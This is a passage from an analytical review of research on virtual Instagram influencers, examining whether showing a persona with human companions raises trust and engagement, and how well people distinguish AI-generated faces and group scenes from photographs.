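| Likelihood of choosing the bar | 3.12 | 3.74 | 3.91 | 3.79 |

The first two columns repeat Study 2 with new participants. The companion raised trust and engagement by about as much as in Study 2, and it also made people more willing to choose the bar. When participants believed that Isla Robin was human, the companion had no detectable effect on any of the three ratings. This is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that company makes anyone look better.

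Calling the solo figure human raised trust by 1.21 points, more than the 0.80 gained by adding a companion to the virtual one. Cascio Rizzo and colleagues write that the companion brought trust almost to the level of a human influencer. The remaining gap of 0.39 points was not statistically significant (p = .086), but with about 70 people in each group, the true gap could be anywhere from zero to about 0.8.

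Cascio Rizzo and colleagues say the label manipulates how human the influencer seems, which Study 2 had only measured. But a label changes what viewers believe, not how the figure looks, so Study 3 varied whether participants took Isla Robin for real. Its analysis traces the companion's effect on engagement through trust alone, without a human-likeness rating. That path accounts for 0.80 × 0.72 ≈ 0.58 of the 0.74-point gain in engagement, and about the same proportion of the gain in willingness to choose the bar. Study 3 therefore strengthens the case that companions raise trust in a persona, but the evidence that they do so by making it seem human still comes from Study 2.

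Much of the argument in Study 3 depends on interactions, which measure how much the companion's effect differs between the virtual and human labels. The companion raised trust by 0.80 points under the virtual label and lowered it by 0.02 under the human label. The interaction test estimates how easily chance could produce a difference that large, and its p values were .005 for trust, .031 for engagement and .043 for choosing the bar. If the true effects are exactly as large as the measured ones, a second experiment of the same size would have about an 80% chance of reaching significance for trust, but little better than an even chance for choosing the bar.

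The preprint also contains errors in the statistics for these tests. For trust it reports F(3, 276) = 14.67 with p = .005, but p is calculated from F, and an F that large would give a p far below .001. An interaction between two labels and two pictures also has one degree of freedom, not three. The effect size printed beside the test implies an F of about 7.9, which fits p = .005. The researchers probably copied the F for the whole model into the line for the interaction. The same explanation fits the other two tests, so the conclusions still appear to hold.

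### Popularity, liking and social proof

A companion might help a persona for reasons other than making it seem human, and Cascio Rizzo and colleagues considered three. They first asked participants in the virtual-influencer groups how popular they thought the influencer was. Those who had seen the companion did not rate the influencer as significantly more popular (p = .334). This is fair evidence against popularity as the explanation, though it comes from a single question put to 133 people.

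Likeability is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the companion did raise it. The researchers reject it because the companion's estimated indirect effect on engagement through likeability was 0.15 points, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.37. But the indirect effect that supports their own theory in Study 2 was nearly the same size, at 0.13 points, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.28. They treat the two explanations differently because only the likeability interval includes zero, and it does so narrowly.

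Social proof is the tendency to treat other people's choices as evidence of quality, so more customers in the picture could make the bar look more worth visiting. The researchers reply that the picture contained the same number of people under both labels, so social proof should have helped the human influencer too.

That reply overlooks how the label changes the number of customers a viewer sees. Someone who thinks Isla Robin is human sees one customer in the solo picture and two in the picture with a companion, while someone who knows Isla Robin is virtual sees none and then one. The first real customer may well be better evidence about a bar than the second. On this account, the companion makes the recommendation more credible because somebody in the picture could have had a drink there, even if Isla Robin seems no more human. This would explain why the gain appeared only under the virtual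 label, and perhaps why so much of the extra trust in Study 2 was not mediated by human-likeness.

Facial expression may also explain some of the effect. In a different part of the thesis, which combines Instagram data with three experiments, Qu found that virtual influencers seemed more uncanny and less trustworthy when they showed negative emotions than when they showed positive ones. People tend to look happier with friends than alone. If Isla Robin smiled more broadly in the picture with the companion, her smile could have contributed to the effect, and it might matter less for a figure whom participants believed to be human. Using an identical image of her face in both pictures would rule this out, and using many pairs of pictures would help rule out other chance differences in posing and lighting. Studies 2 and 3 tested one character endorsing one bar.

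### From a companion to a social tie

Cascio Rizzo and colleagues posted the preprint on 24 January 2023 and have not posted a revised preprint since. By August 2023, according to Cascio Rizzo's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023), the paper had a new title, *Companion Presence and Virtual Influencer's Impact*, included six experiments instead of two, and was under review at the *Journal of Consumer Research*. *Harvard Business Review* had already featured it. Cascio Rizzo (2026) still listed it as under review in January 2026, without naming a journal, and no journal appears to have published it since. The abstracts of the later versions contain no means or sample sizes, so readers can check only the numbers in the original preprint.

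In the abstract for a March 2026 talk at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, Cascio Rizzo and colleagues narrowed their central claim from "companion presence" to "social tie presence", meaning that the persona appears with humans it seems to be interacting with socially. They report that the effect is weaker when the human is merely present, when the companion is virtual, or when the influencer is human, and stronger when the virtual influencer looks less human-like.

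The result about mere presence is the most useful for choosing between explanations. If a companion worked only by showing that a real person drinks at the bar, a stranger at the next table should help as much as a friend, because the stranger is a customer too. The stranger's weaker effect suggests that the relationship itself contributes something, in line with the theory. An operator who places a persona in a crowd should therefore expect less benefit than one who shows it laughing with a friend.

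The finding about looks also fits the theory, since a figure that already looks human has less to gain from companions. But it implies that companions help least with the personas that are now easiest to make. Aitana López, whose generated face looks nearly photographic, would benefit less than a character who is obviously a computer graphic.

The researchers have changed their position on virtual companions. In the preprint, they noted that the association with engagement on real Instagram posts was similar for human and virtual companions. By May 2025, Jonah Berger, one of the three researchers, was telling Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine and podcast, that the effect grows as the companion looks more like a real person. He attributed this to viewers seeing a cartoonish companion and thinking, "Ah, this isn't really a human." His explanation describes viewers who are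 still deciding what the persona is, but participants in Studies 2 and 3 did not have to decide because the researchers had told them what Isla Robin was.

### Human company or virtual company

Qu and Baek reached the opposite conclusion about virtual companions. In 2023 they published three experiments as *Let virtual creatures stay virtual*, which Qu later turned into a chapter of the thesis. The first experiment compared virtual and human influencers.

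In Study 2, Qu and Baek varied the setting. Participants trusted a virtual influencer more, and had a more favourable attitude towards it, when it appeared in a virtual environment rather than a real one. In Study 3, with 302 participants, they varied the companion. A virtual influencer scored 2.71 for trust beside a human and 3.23 beside another virtual character. This difference of 0.52 points is nearly as large as the gain Cascio Rizzo and colleagues got by adding a companion in their Study 2. Consistency theory predicts both of Qu and Baek's results.

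These results do not conflict with the 2023 preprint, because Qu and Baek compared two kinds of companion without showing the persona alone. Their first experiment did test a human-like virtual influencer alone, but with different participants and pictures, so the scores are not directly comparable. That influencer scored 2.63, and one beside a human scored 2.71. If the scores were comparable, a human companion would add almost nothing and a virtual one about 0.6 points. But trust in Isla Robin alone varied between 2.71 and 2.78 even when the picture and question stayed the same, so we can conclude very little from a gap of 0.08 between two experiments.

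Qu and Baek's result conflicts with the later version of Cascio Rizzo and colleagues' paper. If a virtual companion produces a smaller gain than a human one, a persona should do worse beside a virtual character than beside a human, but Qu and Baek found that it did better. Several differences between the experiments might explain this.

In Qu and Baek's pictures, the virtual influencer's human companion was also an influencer. Showing two influencers together invites viewers to compare them, and the virtual one is likely to come off worse, since participants in both research programmes trusted human influencers more. A friend sharing a drink doesn't invite that comparison because the friend isn't presented as an influencer. The pictures may also have differed in how much the two figures seemed to interact. If the human in Qu and Baek's pictures seemed to be present without interacting, the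 March 2026 abstract would lead us to expect little benefit.

The effect could also depend on whether viewers think the companion is human. Berger pointed out in the interview that people looking at a post do not know exactly who is in it. A well-rendered virtual friend may pass for a person on Instagram, and would then work as a human companion. An experiment in which participants know the companion is virtual does not test that case.

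Another reason for caution about Qu and Baek's result is that their analysis adjusted for how attractive participants rated the companion after seeing the picture. Adjustment is meant to remove the influence of unrelated differences, such as a human companion who happens to be better-looking than the virtual one. It works best with a measure taken before the experiment or from other people, because the picture itself may affect a rating given afterwards. For example, if a human looks out of place beside a rendered figure, participants might find both less appealing. Adjusting for the companion's attractiveness would then remove part of the effect under study. In other circumstances, it could create a difference that was not there. Having a separate group rate the companions in isolation would have avoided the problem.

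Some of the interaction effects in Qu and Baek's paper are also close to the .05 threshold, and some of the printed F values do not match their p values, as in the preprint. So perhaps neither team has found a stable difference between human and virtual companions. An experiment could settle much of this by showing the same persona alone, with a human, and with a virtual character, and varying whether the companion interacts with the persona (half of the companion pictures) or ignores it (the other half).

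### Unease beside a real person

No independent team appears to have repeated either paper's companion experiment. The closest studies put virtual influencers beside real people in advertisements, and their results are mixed.

In an experiment with 242 participants, Ham, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *The 'Mixed' Reality of Virtual Brand Endorsers* that some realistic elements made a virtual influencer seem more human and more authentic. The benefit shrank when a single post contained too much reality, such as the influencer consuming a real brand's product with a real human. In a study of 244 social media users, Ham and Li's *Too real for comfort?* found that participants felt discomfort when a realistic-looking virtual influencer ate next to a real human.

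This is close to the scene that Cascio Rizzo and colleagues recommend, a persona sharing a meal with friends. The uncanny valley would also predict the discomfort. But eating may be the larger part of the problem. A viewer who knows that a character cannot eat may find the meal absurd with or without company. Isla Robin, by contrast, only endorsed a bar. The two lines of work may agree on one point, since Ham and Li used realistic-looking influencers, and the 2026 abstract reports weaker companion effects for personas that look more human.

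*Are Virtual Influencers More Effective in Real-World Advertisement Settings?* (*Journal of Advertising Research*, 2024) is more favourable to human companions. According to the *Current Issue Summary* (2024) from the journal's publisher, the Advertising Research Foundation (ARF), pairing a virtual influencer with a human made the influencer seem more authentic and improved attitudes towards it. A longer ARF summary, *Are virtual influencers more effective in real world settings*, adds that viewers responded best when the influencer appeared with real humans and endorsed real-world products. Nearly the same combination weakened the effect for Ham and colleagues a year earlier. Authenticity also differs from trust, since a persona can seem true to itself without seeming like a reliable judge of bars.

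Gutuleac, Baima and colleagues (2024) studied unease directly in two experiments, reported in *Will virtual influencers overcome the uncanny valley?* More human-like virtual influencers generally seemed more uncanny, and this affected consumers' intentions. In the second experiment, social cues weakened the link between human-likeness and uncanniness. If a companion counts as such a cue, this result contradicts the idea that real companions make an almost-human face look more obviously artificial.

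How far it applies to companions depends on what the cues were. Ham and colleagues use the phrase for another person in the picture, but researchers also use it for greetings, voices and other signs of sociability. The cues may have weakened the connection between human-likeness and uncanniness by making very human-like influencers less uncanny or by making less human-like ones more uncanny, and only the first would help an influencer. Whatever the cues were, Gutuleac and colleagues' main finding is a problem for the four-link chain, because it means that greater human-likeness can put people off.

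The kind of relationship may matter as much as the presence of another person. Karimkhan, Feng and Ham (2026), in *When Virtual Influencers Cross Relational Boundaries*, examined reactions to human-like virtual influencers in relationships with human characters, including sexual relationships. They propose that viewers respond to a "mind perception gap", the difference between the mental capacities a role requires and those viewers attribute to the influencer. Posing next to somebody at a party requires very little, comforting a friend requires empathy, and being somebody's partner requires feelings that most people would not attribute to a computer graphic. If this is right, a closer tie might make a persona seem more human up to a point and then backfire, and a study that recorded only whether a companion was present would average the two effects.

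### The missing condition: no label

Neither research team has tested whether showing a persona with companions makes people believe it is a real person. Both told the participants who saw a virtual influencer that it was virtual. This is a sensible way to study human-likeness because it keeps belief constant, but it leaves out people who come across Aitana López while scrolling and miss the words "virtual soul" in the bio.

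In Study 3 by Cascio Rizzo and colleagues, trust in the solo figure was 1.21 points higher when participants thought it was human. This allows a rough estimate for viewers who see no label. Suppose that 40% of them take the solo persona for real and that adding a companion raises this to 50%. If believing the persona is real raises trust by the same 1.21 points without a label, the extra believers would raise average trust by only about 0.12 points. To match the 0.80-point gain among people who knew the persona was synthetic, the companion would have to deceive an additional two-thirds of all viewers.

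Viewers who already believe that the persona is a person might not respond to the companion, since trust in the "human" Isla Robin did not change. A companion could therefore help less on an unlabelled account than on a labelled one, because fewer viewers would have doubts for it to relieve. Cascio Rizzo and colleagues' theory is consistent with this, but nobody has tested it.

In a suitable experiment, participants would see a persona alone, with a human companion or with a virtual one. Half of them would be told that the persona is virtual, and the other half would be told nothing. The experiment would use a few dozen personas so that no single picture decided the outcome, and would keep each persona's face and pose the same in all three versions. It would also include photographs of real people, alone and with friends, to check whether the companion had only changed response bias.

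Asking whether the person exists suggests to participants that the person might be fake, so that question should come after the trust rating or the trusting decision. Participants could first describe the picture in their own words, then estimate the likelihood, from 0 to 100%, that each figure in it is an actual person. A separate group could rate human-likeness.

Such an experiment needs many more participants than the existing ones had. It would need about 385 for each version to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of viewers who think the persona is real. With three versions, each shown under two labelling conditions, the total is roughly 2,300, not counting participants who rate human-likeness or see the photographs of real people.

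If the companion raised trust equally with and without the label, and did not change how many people took the persona for real, human-likeness or liking would better explain the effect. If it raised both trust and the share of people fooled, but only without the label, the added trust would come from deception, and a label such as Instagram's would remove most of the companion's value.

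## What real Instagram posts show

In the experiments with Isla Robin, participants looked at one character in one bar and said what they would do. Real accounts offer thousands of pictures and a record of what people did. But operators choose when to show a persona with somebody rather than assigning companions at random, and they may do so in posts that would have done well anyway.

In Study 1 of their preprint, Cascio Rizzo and colleagues analysed 9,766 Instagram posts from 28 virtual influencers, obtained from an influencer marketing agency. Google's face-detection software counted the faces in 19,158 pictures, and the researchers classed a post as having a companion if any of its pictures showed more than one face. They then checked by hand that the influencer was in the picture. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis coded another 1,047 videos.

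Counting faces is a crude way to find companions. It includes strangers in the background and misses friends who have turned away from the camera. If friends help more than strangers, as the team now reports, counting both together would make the average effect look smaller.

The average post had 18,292 likes and 305 comments, so about 98% of the engagement in this study is likes.

### An estimate that shrinks

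The posts ranged from 15 likes to about 2.2 million. The researchers therefore used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary this widely. It models the logarithm of the engagement that a post can expect:

log(expected engagement) = β₀ + β₁ × companion + controls.

Here "companion" is 1 if the post shows a companion and 0 if it does not. Raising e to the power β₁ gives the incidence rate ratio, or IRR. An IRR of 1 means companions make no difference. An IRR of 1.27 means a post with a companion gets 27% more engagement than an otherwise similar post without one, such as 12,700 likes and comments instead of 10,000.

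With no controls, the IRR was 1.70. That figure compares all posts with a companion to all posts without one, so it may partly reflect differences between popular and obscure accounts. The researchers then controlled for the account's followers and verification badge, the picture's colours, objects and facial expressions, the caption's topic and wording, and the time of posting. The IRR fell to 1.27, the basis for the preprint's headline claim of 27% more engagement.

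Further checks reduced it again. The confidence intervals in the table follow from the preprint's test statistics.

| Analysis | Extra engagement with a companion | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 70% | 57% to 84% |
| With controls | 27% | 18% to 37% |
| Also controlling for engagement with the previous post | 14% | 6% to 23% |
| Using the logarithm of engagement | 12% | 4% to 22% |
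| Comparing matched posts | 13% | 4% to 23% |

The previous post is a useful control because it shows how popular the account was at the time. The researchers seem to have had only one follower count per account, since they describe it as not varying over time. A 2016 post by Lil Miquela would then have the same follower count as one from 2022. If a studio began to show its character with other people only after the account had become popular, companions would appear to raise engagement even if they had no effect. In the main model, a larger following was even associated with slightly less engagement (IRR 0.92), which suggests that follower count did not adequately control for popularity.

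The analysis of logarithms gives less weight to extremely popular posts. Its estimate is 12%, compared with 27% in the main model. If both used the same posts and controls, as the preprint implies, the drop suggests that a few very popular posts with companions account for much of the 27%.

To match posts, the researchers first estimated how likely each one was to include a companion, given its other features. They then paired posts that had a companion with posts that had none but were about equally likely to include one, and discarded any without a close match. This made the two groups similar in the features the researchers measured, but they may still have differed in others, such as how much a studio spent on the picture. Because matching discards posts, some of the drop to 13% may also come from studying a different set of posts.

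The researchers controlled for how happy the persona looked, the objects in the scene and caption words like "together". A companion may affect all of these, so the estimates leave out any benefit that comes through them. Still, the difference was 12% to 14% in three different checks, and that range is a better summary of Study 1 than 27%.

Even those intervals are probably too narrow. The 9,766 posts come from only 28 accounts, and posts from the same account share an audience, a style and a studio. The preprint's main text does not describe adjusting the standard errors for this. It reports "similar results" when comparing each influencer's posts with that influencer's other posts, but gives no figure.

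An average over 28 accounts may also hide large differences between them. *Predicting Engagement with Sponsored Content Across Account Types on Instagram* (2026), which analyzed more than 15 million posts from over 700,000 accounts, shows that the same posting habit can raise engagement for one type and size of account and lower it for another. It also finds that engagement follows different patterns for institutional accounts than for individual creators. Lu do Magalu is arguably both, since she is a character with a personality and the public face of a retailer.

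### Human influencers and posts that sell

To check whether companions make anyone's posts more popular, Cascio Rizzo and colleagues matched each virtual influencer's post with one from a pool of 22,411 posts by 1,429 human influencers. In the combined sample, showing a companion was associated with 14% more engagement for virtual influencers (IRR 1.144) and 3% more for human ones (IRR 1.026). The increase for humans was not statistically significant (confidence interval about −1% to 6%). The difference between the two kinds of influencer was significant, though not by a wide margin (p = .027).

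The result for human influencers agrees with older evidence. In a 2014 study of 1.1 million Instagram photos, Saeideh Bakhshi and colleagues found that pictures with faces were 38% more likely to receive likes, but that the number of faces made no difference. So it seems unlikely that people just prefer pictures with more people in them, and the comparison with human influencers is Study 1's best support for the theory.

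However, the comparison matches the posts but not the companions in them. A human influencer with a modest following mostly appears with friends and relatives. A virtual influencer appears with whomever the studio can hire or render, and a living companion was unusual enough for a computer-graphics character to attract attention. The novelty of the pairing or the companion's fame could therefore produce the same pattern as human-likeness.

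*Real Talk, Virtual Faces* (2026) compares 69,498 YouTube comments on three virtual influencers and three human ones, paired for similar subjects, subscriber numbers and posting schedules. It does not attribute the differences between the virtual and human influencers to virtuality, because their audiences and styles may still differ. Study 1 makes a stronger claim for its matching, but the same caution should apply.

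The theory also predicts that companions will matter most when viewers have the most reason for distrust. Cascio Rizzo and colleagues tested this with posts that named one of 1,000 well-known brands or showed a logo. Such posts received 32% less engagement than others (IRR 0.676). The interaction between companions and brands had an IRR of 1.368, which means that the IRR for companions was 1.368 times as large for branded posts as for unbranded ones, not that companions raised engagement with branded posts by 37%.

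If the 32% penalty applies to posts without a companion, as it would in a standard model of this type, the penalty for posts with a companion is much smaller:

0.676 × 1.368 ≈ 0.92.

So a brand cost a solo post about a third of its engagement, but it cost a post with a companion only about 8%.

Among the branded posts, the researchers looked for 53 words that urge people to buy, such as "sale" and "gift". Posts with such words received 18% less engagement, and the interaction with showing a companion was 1.085 (p = .037). By the same calculation, a companion reduces that drop from 18% to about 11%. This result is much weaker than the one for brands.

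Both results fit the theory, but advertising budgets could explain them too. In 2019 Calvin Klein released an advertisement in which the model Bella Hadid kissed Lil Miquela, and the company apologised after viewers accused it of exploiting queer relationships for attention. A post from a campaign like that names a brand and shows a companion, but it also features a celebrity, is promoted by a large company and may start an argument. An ordinary branded post showing the persona alone with a product has none of those extra advantages. Study 1 did not measure trust or human-likeness, so it cannot show that viewers trusted branded posts more when they included a companion.

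### Human and virtual companions

According to a footnote in the preprint, posts with a real person received 28% more engagement than posts with no companion (IRR 1.277), and posts with another virtual character received 16% more (IRR 1.164).

These numbers could support either the preprint's claim that the two effects are similar or Berger's later view that human-looking companions work better. The 28% increase is well above the 16% increase, but the preprint gives no standard errors for the two estimates and no test of the difference. Judging by the precision of the overall estimate, the difference is probably not statistically significant. The later, unpublished versions of the paper may contain stronger evidence.

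Even if the gap is real, it might not come from how human the companion looks. Bermuda and Blawko, the virtual characters who appeared with Lil Miquela, belonged to the same company and had 266,100 and 139,000 followers when the preprint came out, while Lil Miquela had about 3 million. A living singer or athlete can bring in millions of people who have never followed a virtual influencer. To separate the effects of looks and fame, a researcher would have to compare human and virtual companions with similar followings.

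### Newer accounts and the most successful posts

Most of the posts in Study 1 predate good image generators. In *Characteristics of Human-Like Virtual Profiles in Relation to Audience Reach and Engagement*, Lebrecht, Tam and colleagues (2026) studied a newer population of 157 human-like female personas, each with more than 100,000 Instagram followers. They classified 143 as photorealistic and 14 as visibly computer-generated.

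For pictures, the researchers looked closely at any post that had more likes than the account had followers. Eight images met this threshold, and four of them showed more than one figure. One showed a persona in a car with a famous athlete. Another included a very well-known virtual influencer, whose account had also liked the post.

We can't tell whether four out of eight is unusual without knowing how often these accounts' ordinary posts show company. Lebrecht and colleagues report how common dark hair and computer-generated looks are in the full sample, but not how common company is. If 10% of the accounts' pictures include a second figure, four or more out of eight would happen by chance only about once in 200 tries. If half do, we should expect four. If 70% do, company is rarer among the most-liked pictures than elsewhere. With so few images, the share of posts this successful that show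 company could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%.

Coding a random sample of ordinary posts would supply the missing number. In *AI Influencers*, Ramahí-García, Dopico-Rodríguez and Abuín-Penas (2026) coded 1,910 posts by 13 AI-generated personas, including Aitana López, with a separate category for pictures of the persona with others. But accounts needed only 10,000 followers to be included, so their rate would be an imperfect baseline for much larger accounts. They also suggest that the limits of image generators at the time, such as trouble keeping a character's face consistent between pictures, may have shaped what these accounts posted. If so, pictures with companions may have come disproportionately from more skilled operators, whose posts would do better for other reasons.

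Lebrecht and colleagues changed their account of companions between drafts. In the abstract submitted in October 2025, they wrote that posts showing a persona with a human "did not outperform" posts without one, and suggested that audiences bond with the persona itself. That draft covered 25 top accounts and measured engagement as views relative to followers. In the published version, they used likes instead and described companions as a "particularly robust pattern" among the top images. Yet only one of the 11 videos with the highest like rates showed two virtual characters together, and the researchers note that many of these videos had a single performer. The evidence on companions therefore depends on whether the posts are images or videos, and on whether engagement is measured by views or likes.

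A persona can reach an enormous audience without passing for a real woman. Openly artificial characters were only 9% of the profiles in the published paper, but they made seven of the 12 videos (58%) with more than 20 million views. If the 12 videos are independent, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. One of the videos, with nearly 40 million views, showed an obviously computer-generated character next to a real person.

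Account size and age could explain this result, so it doesn't show that looking artificial helps. Several of the computer-generated characters have older accounts with huge followings, and many of the most-viewed videos came from the largest accounts. Older accounts have also had more time to post, which gives them more chances of a hit. A fair test would compare these characters' share of the most-viewed videos with their share of all videos, and would compare their accounts with photorealistic ones of similar size.

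Lebrecht and colleagues contrast this result with the 11 videos that had more likes than their account had followers. Nine of these came from photorealistic personas, which they interpret as a shift towards realism when the goal is engagement. But photorealistic personas made up 91% of the profiles and only 82% of these videos, so they were slightly under-represented here too. Eleven videos are too few to show that realism helped or hurt.

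The researchers found the accounts through their own personal Instagram account, so the platform's recommendations may have influenced which personas they saw. They also did not ask viewers whether the personas looked real. The label "photorealistic" therefore reflects the researchers' judgment and cannot show how many people took a persona for real.

### What a like can show

Instagram makes it easy for a companion's fans to add their likes to a persona's post. Since 2021, two accounts have been able to publish a post jointly, so that it appears to both sets of followers and combines their likes in one total. Suppose a persona with 150,000 followers usually gets 6,000 likes, then publishes a joint post with an athlete who has 20 million followers. If one in a hundred of the athlete's followers likes the post, it gains 200,000 likes, more than the persona's follower count, even if the persona's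 own followers react as usual.

Dividing likes by followers, as Lebrecht and colleagues do, makes this problem worse, because the athlete's fans add likes without being counted as followers. It also penalises older accounts whose followers have lost interest. Lil Miquela's following shrank by 141,837 in a year, and the account ranked in the 14th percentile for engagement on Instagram, according to figures the data company CreatorDB gave Digiday.

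Cascio Rizzo and colleagues controlled for the number of accounts that a caption mentioned, but a mention of Rosalía counted the same as a mention of the photographer. Celebrities can also attract attention without a tag, because people stop scrolling when they recognise a face. A better analysis would include the follower counts of everyone tagged, or leave out posts with famous companions. If the 13% difference remained among posts with unknown companions, the companions' fame could not explain it.

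Instagram's ranking system also makes likes harder to interpret, because it tends to show a post to more people when the first viewers respond well. If 5% of viewers like a solo picture and 5.2% like the version with a friend, the second version's like rate is 4% higher. If the platform then shows that version to 9% more people, it gets 13% more likes. Study 1 has no data on how many people saw each post, so it cannot show whether a persona got more likes because viewers liked it more or because more people saw it. The videos in the study by Lebrecht and colleagues do have view counts, but Instagram was heavily promoting short videos at the time.

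These problems matter more because likes are a poor sign of trust. People like pictures because they are funny, sexy or strange, or because a friend is in them. Lebrecht and colleagues suggest that ridicule may explain some of the likes for three personas with extremely large bodies. A study summarised by the Advertising Research Foundation links engagement with virtual influencers to envy and to a sense that the influencer deserves its success, but people can envy an influencer such as Lil Miquela without believing her captions.

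Comments take more effort than likes, so they might be a better sign that a persona has made an impression. In Study 1, posts with companions received 28% more likes than other posts but only 6% more comments, and the difference in comments was not statistically significant (p = .071). If companions made followers treat a persona more like a person, we might expect followers to talk to it more. Such a small difference does not fit that expectation well, although the comments also include insults and conversations between followers.

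Random assignment would solve most of these problems and is feasible on a real platform. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a randomised field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers, which varied how human-like the influencers were and whether viewers were told they were AI-generated. An operator could test the effect of companions in the same way, by showing randomly chosen users the same persona, caption and product, with an unknown friend in half of the pictures. Counting responses per viewer would keep the ranking system from inflating the result, and using an unknown friend would avoid extra responses from the friend's own fans.

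## Whether people can tell synthetic faces and group scenes from photographs

Tests in which participants try to pick out AI-made images from among photographs give some evidence of whether viewers take a persona for a real person. Likes and comments cannot show this. Most of these tests use single faces, so they apply best to pictures of a persona alone, but one large experiment also included groups.

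### Single faces

In 2023 Elizabeth Miller and colleagues reported that people judged some AI-generated faces, especially White ones, to be human more often than photographs of real people, an effect they called AI hyperrealism. The faces came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one program to produce faces that a second program often misclassifies as photographs. The researchers suggested that GAN faces look more average and familiar than real ones, and that people mistake these qualities for signs that a face is real.

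Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with a newer GAN, StyleGAN3, in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. Their 123 untrained participants of ordinary ability correctly identified only about 30% of the AI faces. They wrongly called a higher percentage of the photographs AI-made, so their d′, a measure of sensitivity that is 0 for guessing, was negative.

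Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps to form a picture. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, showed young adults Firefly faces for 2.75 seconds each. Participants judged 43% of the AI faces real, compared with 74% of the photographs, so the study found no hyperrealism, in which AI faces are judged real more often than photographs. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, found similar accuracy even after removing the colour, hair and background. But Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately chose difficult Midjourney images, and users did only slightly better than guessing.

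Two other teams tested faces from ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and got very different results. Their papers are *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) and *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026). The d′ values marked "about" in the table are calculated from the averages printed in the studies.

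| Study | Participants | Source of AI faces | Correct answers | d′ | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues, untrained | 123 | StyleGAN3 | About 30% of AI faces | About −0.48 | Towards "real" |
| Kramer and colleagues, invented people | 110 | GPT-4o | 43% | −0.50 | Towards "real" |
| Kramer and colleagues, celebrities | 115 | GPT-4o | 52% | 0.10 | Towards "real" |
| Pavão | 165 | Midjourney | 54% | Not given | Not given |
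| Sulimani and colleagues | 54 | Generated Photos (a website) | 65% | About 0.76 | None |
| Ivory and colleagues | 172 | Adobe Firefly | 65% | 0.85 | Towards "real" |
| Kim and Kim | 1,664 | GPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 | 85% | About 2.1 | Almost none |

Participants recognised about 28% of the GPT-4o faces of invented people as AI-generated in the study by Kramer and colleagues, and about 80% of the GPT-4o faces in Kim and Kim's study. Both teams took the photographs for these tests from the same Flickr collection, but they made the AI faces differently. Kramer and colleagues gave ChatGPT each photograph to imitate, then adjusted the colour, contrast and blur of the result to match the original. Kim and Kim had the generator describe each photograph and make a face from the description, without those adjustments. Their participants were volunteers who had come across the test online, and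 they practised on four pictures with feedback. How well a synthetic face passes for a photograph evidently depends on the operator's editing and the audience, as well as on the generator.

The celebrity pictures are relevant to companions too, because an operator could generate a picture of a persona with a famous friend. Familiarity with a celebrity mostly made people readier to believe that a picture was real. Kramer and colleagues estimated that people most familiar with a celebrity had a 29% chance of spotting an AI image, compared with 34% for those least familiar, and a 79% chance of recognising a genuine photograph, compared with 59%.

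In another experiment, participants could compare each celebrity picture with two photographs labelled as real, and they identified about 56% of the AI images. Followers can look up real photographs of a famous companion, but none exist of an invented persona. A viewer who checks may therefore recognize the picture as fake because of the famous companion.

### Portraits, full bodies and groups

In 2024, Kamali and colleagues compared pictures of single people with pictures of groups on a public website where 50,444 people made 749,828 judgments. The comparison comes from the main phase, in which 37,568 people judged the team's 599 pictures. The AI images came from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion.

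The researchers divided the pictures into four types. A portrait shows one person's face and torso, often in front of a blurred background, while a full-body picture shows the whole person and the surroundings. A posed group shows several people posing for the camera, and a candid group shows them doing something together without posing.

| Scene | AI images identified | Photographs identified | Approximate d′ | Approximate c |
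|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 72.7% | 71.1% | 1.16 | −0.02 |
| Full body | 77.2% | 75.5% | 1.44 | −0.03 |
| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% | 1.44 | 0.01 |
| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% | 1.29 | 0.02 |

The last two columns follow from the first two. For portraits, the hit rate is 0.727 and the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.711 = 0.289, so

d′ = z(0.727) − z(0.289) ≈ 0.60 + 0.56 = 1.16.

These values are rough because they pool people of different ability and pictures of different difficulty. The differences between scene types are more informative than the values.

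AI images of groups are easier to detect than AI portraits. A viewer with no response bias would classify about 72% of portraits and 76% of posed groups correctly. But a full-body picture of one person is as easy to detect as a posed group, and easier than a candid group. Showing more than a face seems to matter more than adding people. On these figures, replacing a close-up with a group picture adds some risk of detection for an operator, but replacing a full-length fashion shot with one does not.

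Response bias (c) was close to zero for every type of scene, so including friends in the picture did not make viewers more likely to call any image real. However, participants learned the answer after every picture, which would tend to correct such a bias. People new to the test were at first biased toward calling pictures fake, and did so 63% of the time, but this bias faded after a few images.

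The differences between scenes are less certain than the experiment's size suggests. Kamali and colleagues give margins of error of about half a percentage point for most scene types, but they calculated these from individual responses, so the margins apply only to these particular pictures. When the researchers averaged over pictures instead, the interval for all the AI images together ran from 74% to 77%. It would be about twice as wide for a quarter as many pictures. The 3.5-point gap between AI portraits and AI posed groups could therefore be partly due to which pictures the team happened to make.

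The team's image selection probably made AI-generated groups look more convincing than they usually were in 2024. They chose the best 450 AI images from more than 3,000. Stable Diffusion had so much trouble with groups that three-quarters of its images in the final set were portraits. For the comparison of scenes, the researchers left out 68 AI images that more than 90% of participants had recognized as AI. They note that obvious errors were especially hard to avoid outside portraits.

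The researchers measured the effect of selection by taking 39 of the chosen images and generating at least 11 new ones from each prompt without picking the best. The chosen images were harder to detect than 84% of the new ones. Instagram operators also select their pictures, so their most convincing images matter more than their average ones. AI portraits were more often among the most convincing, with 16% in the tenth of images that participants found hardest, compared with 3% of the posed groups.

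### Where group pictures go wrong

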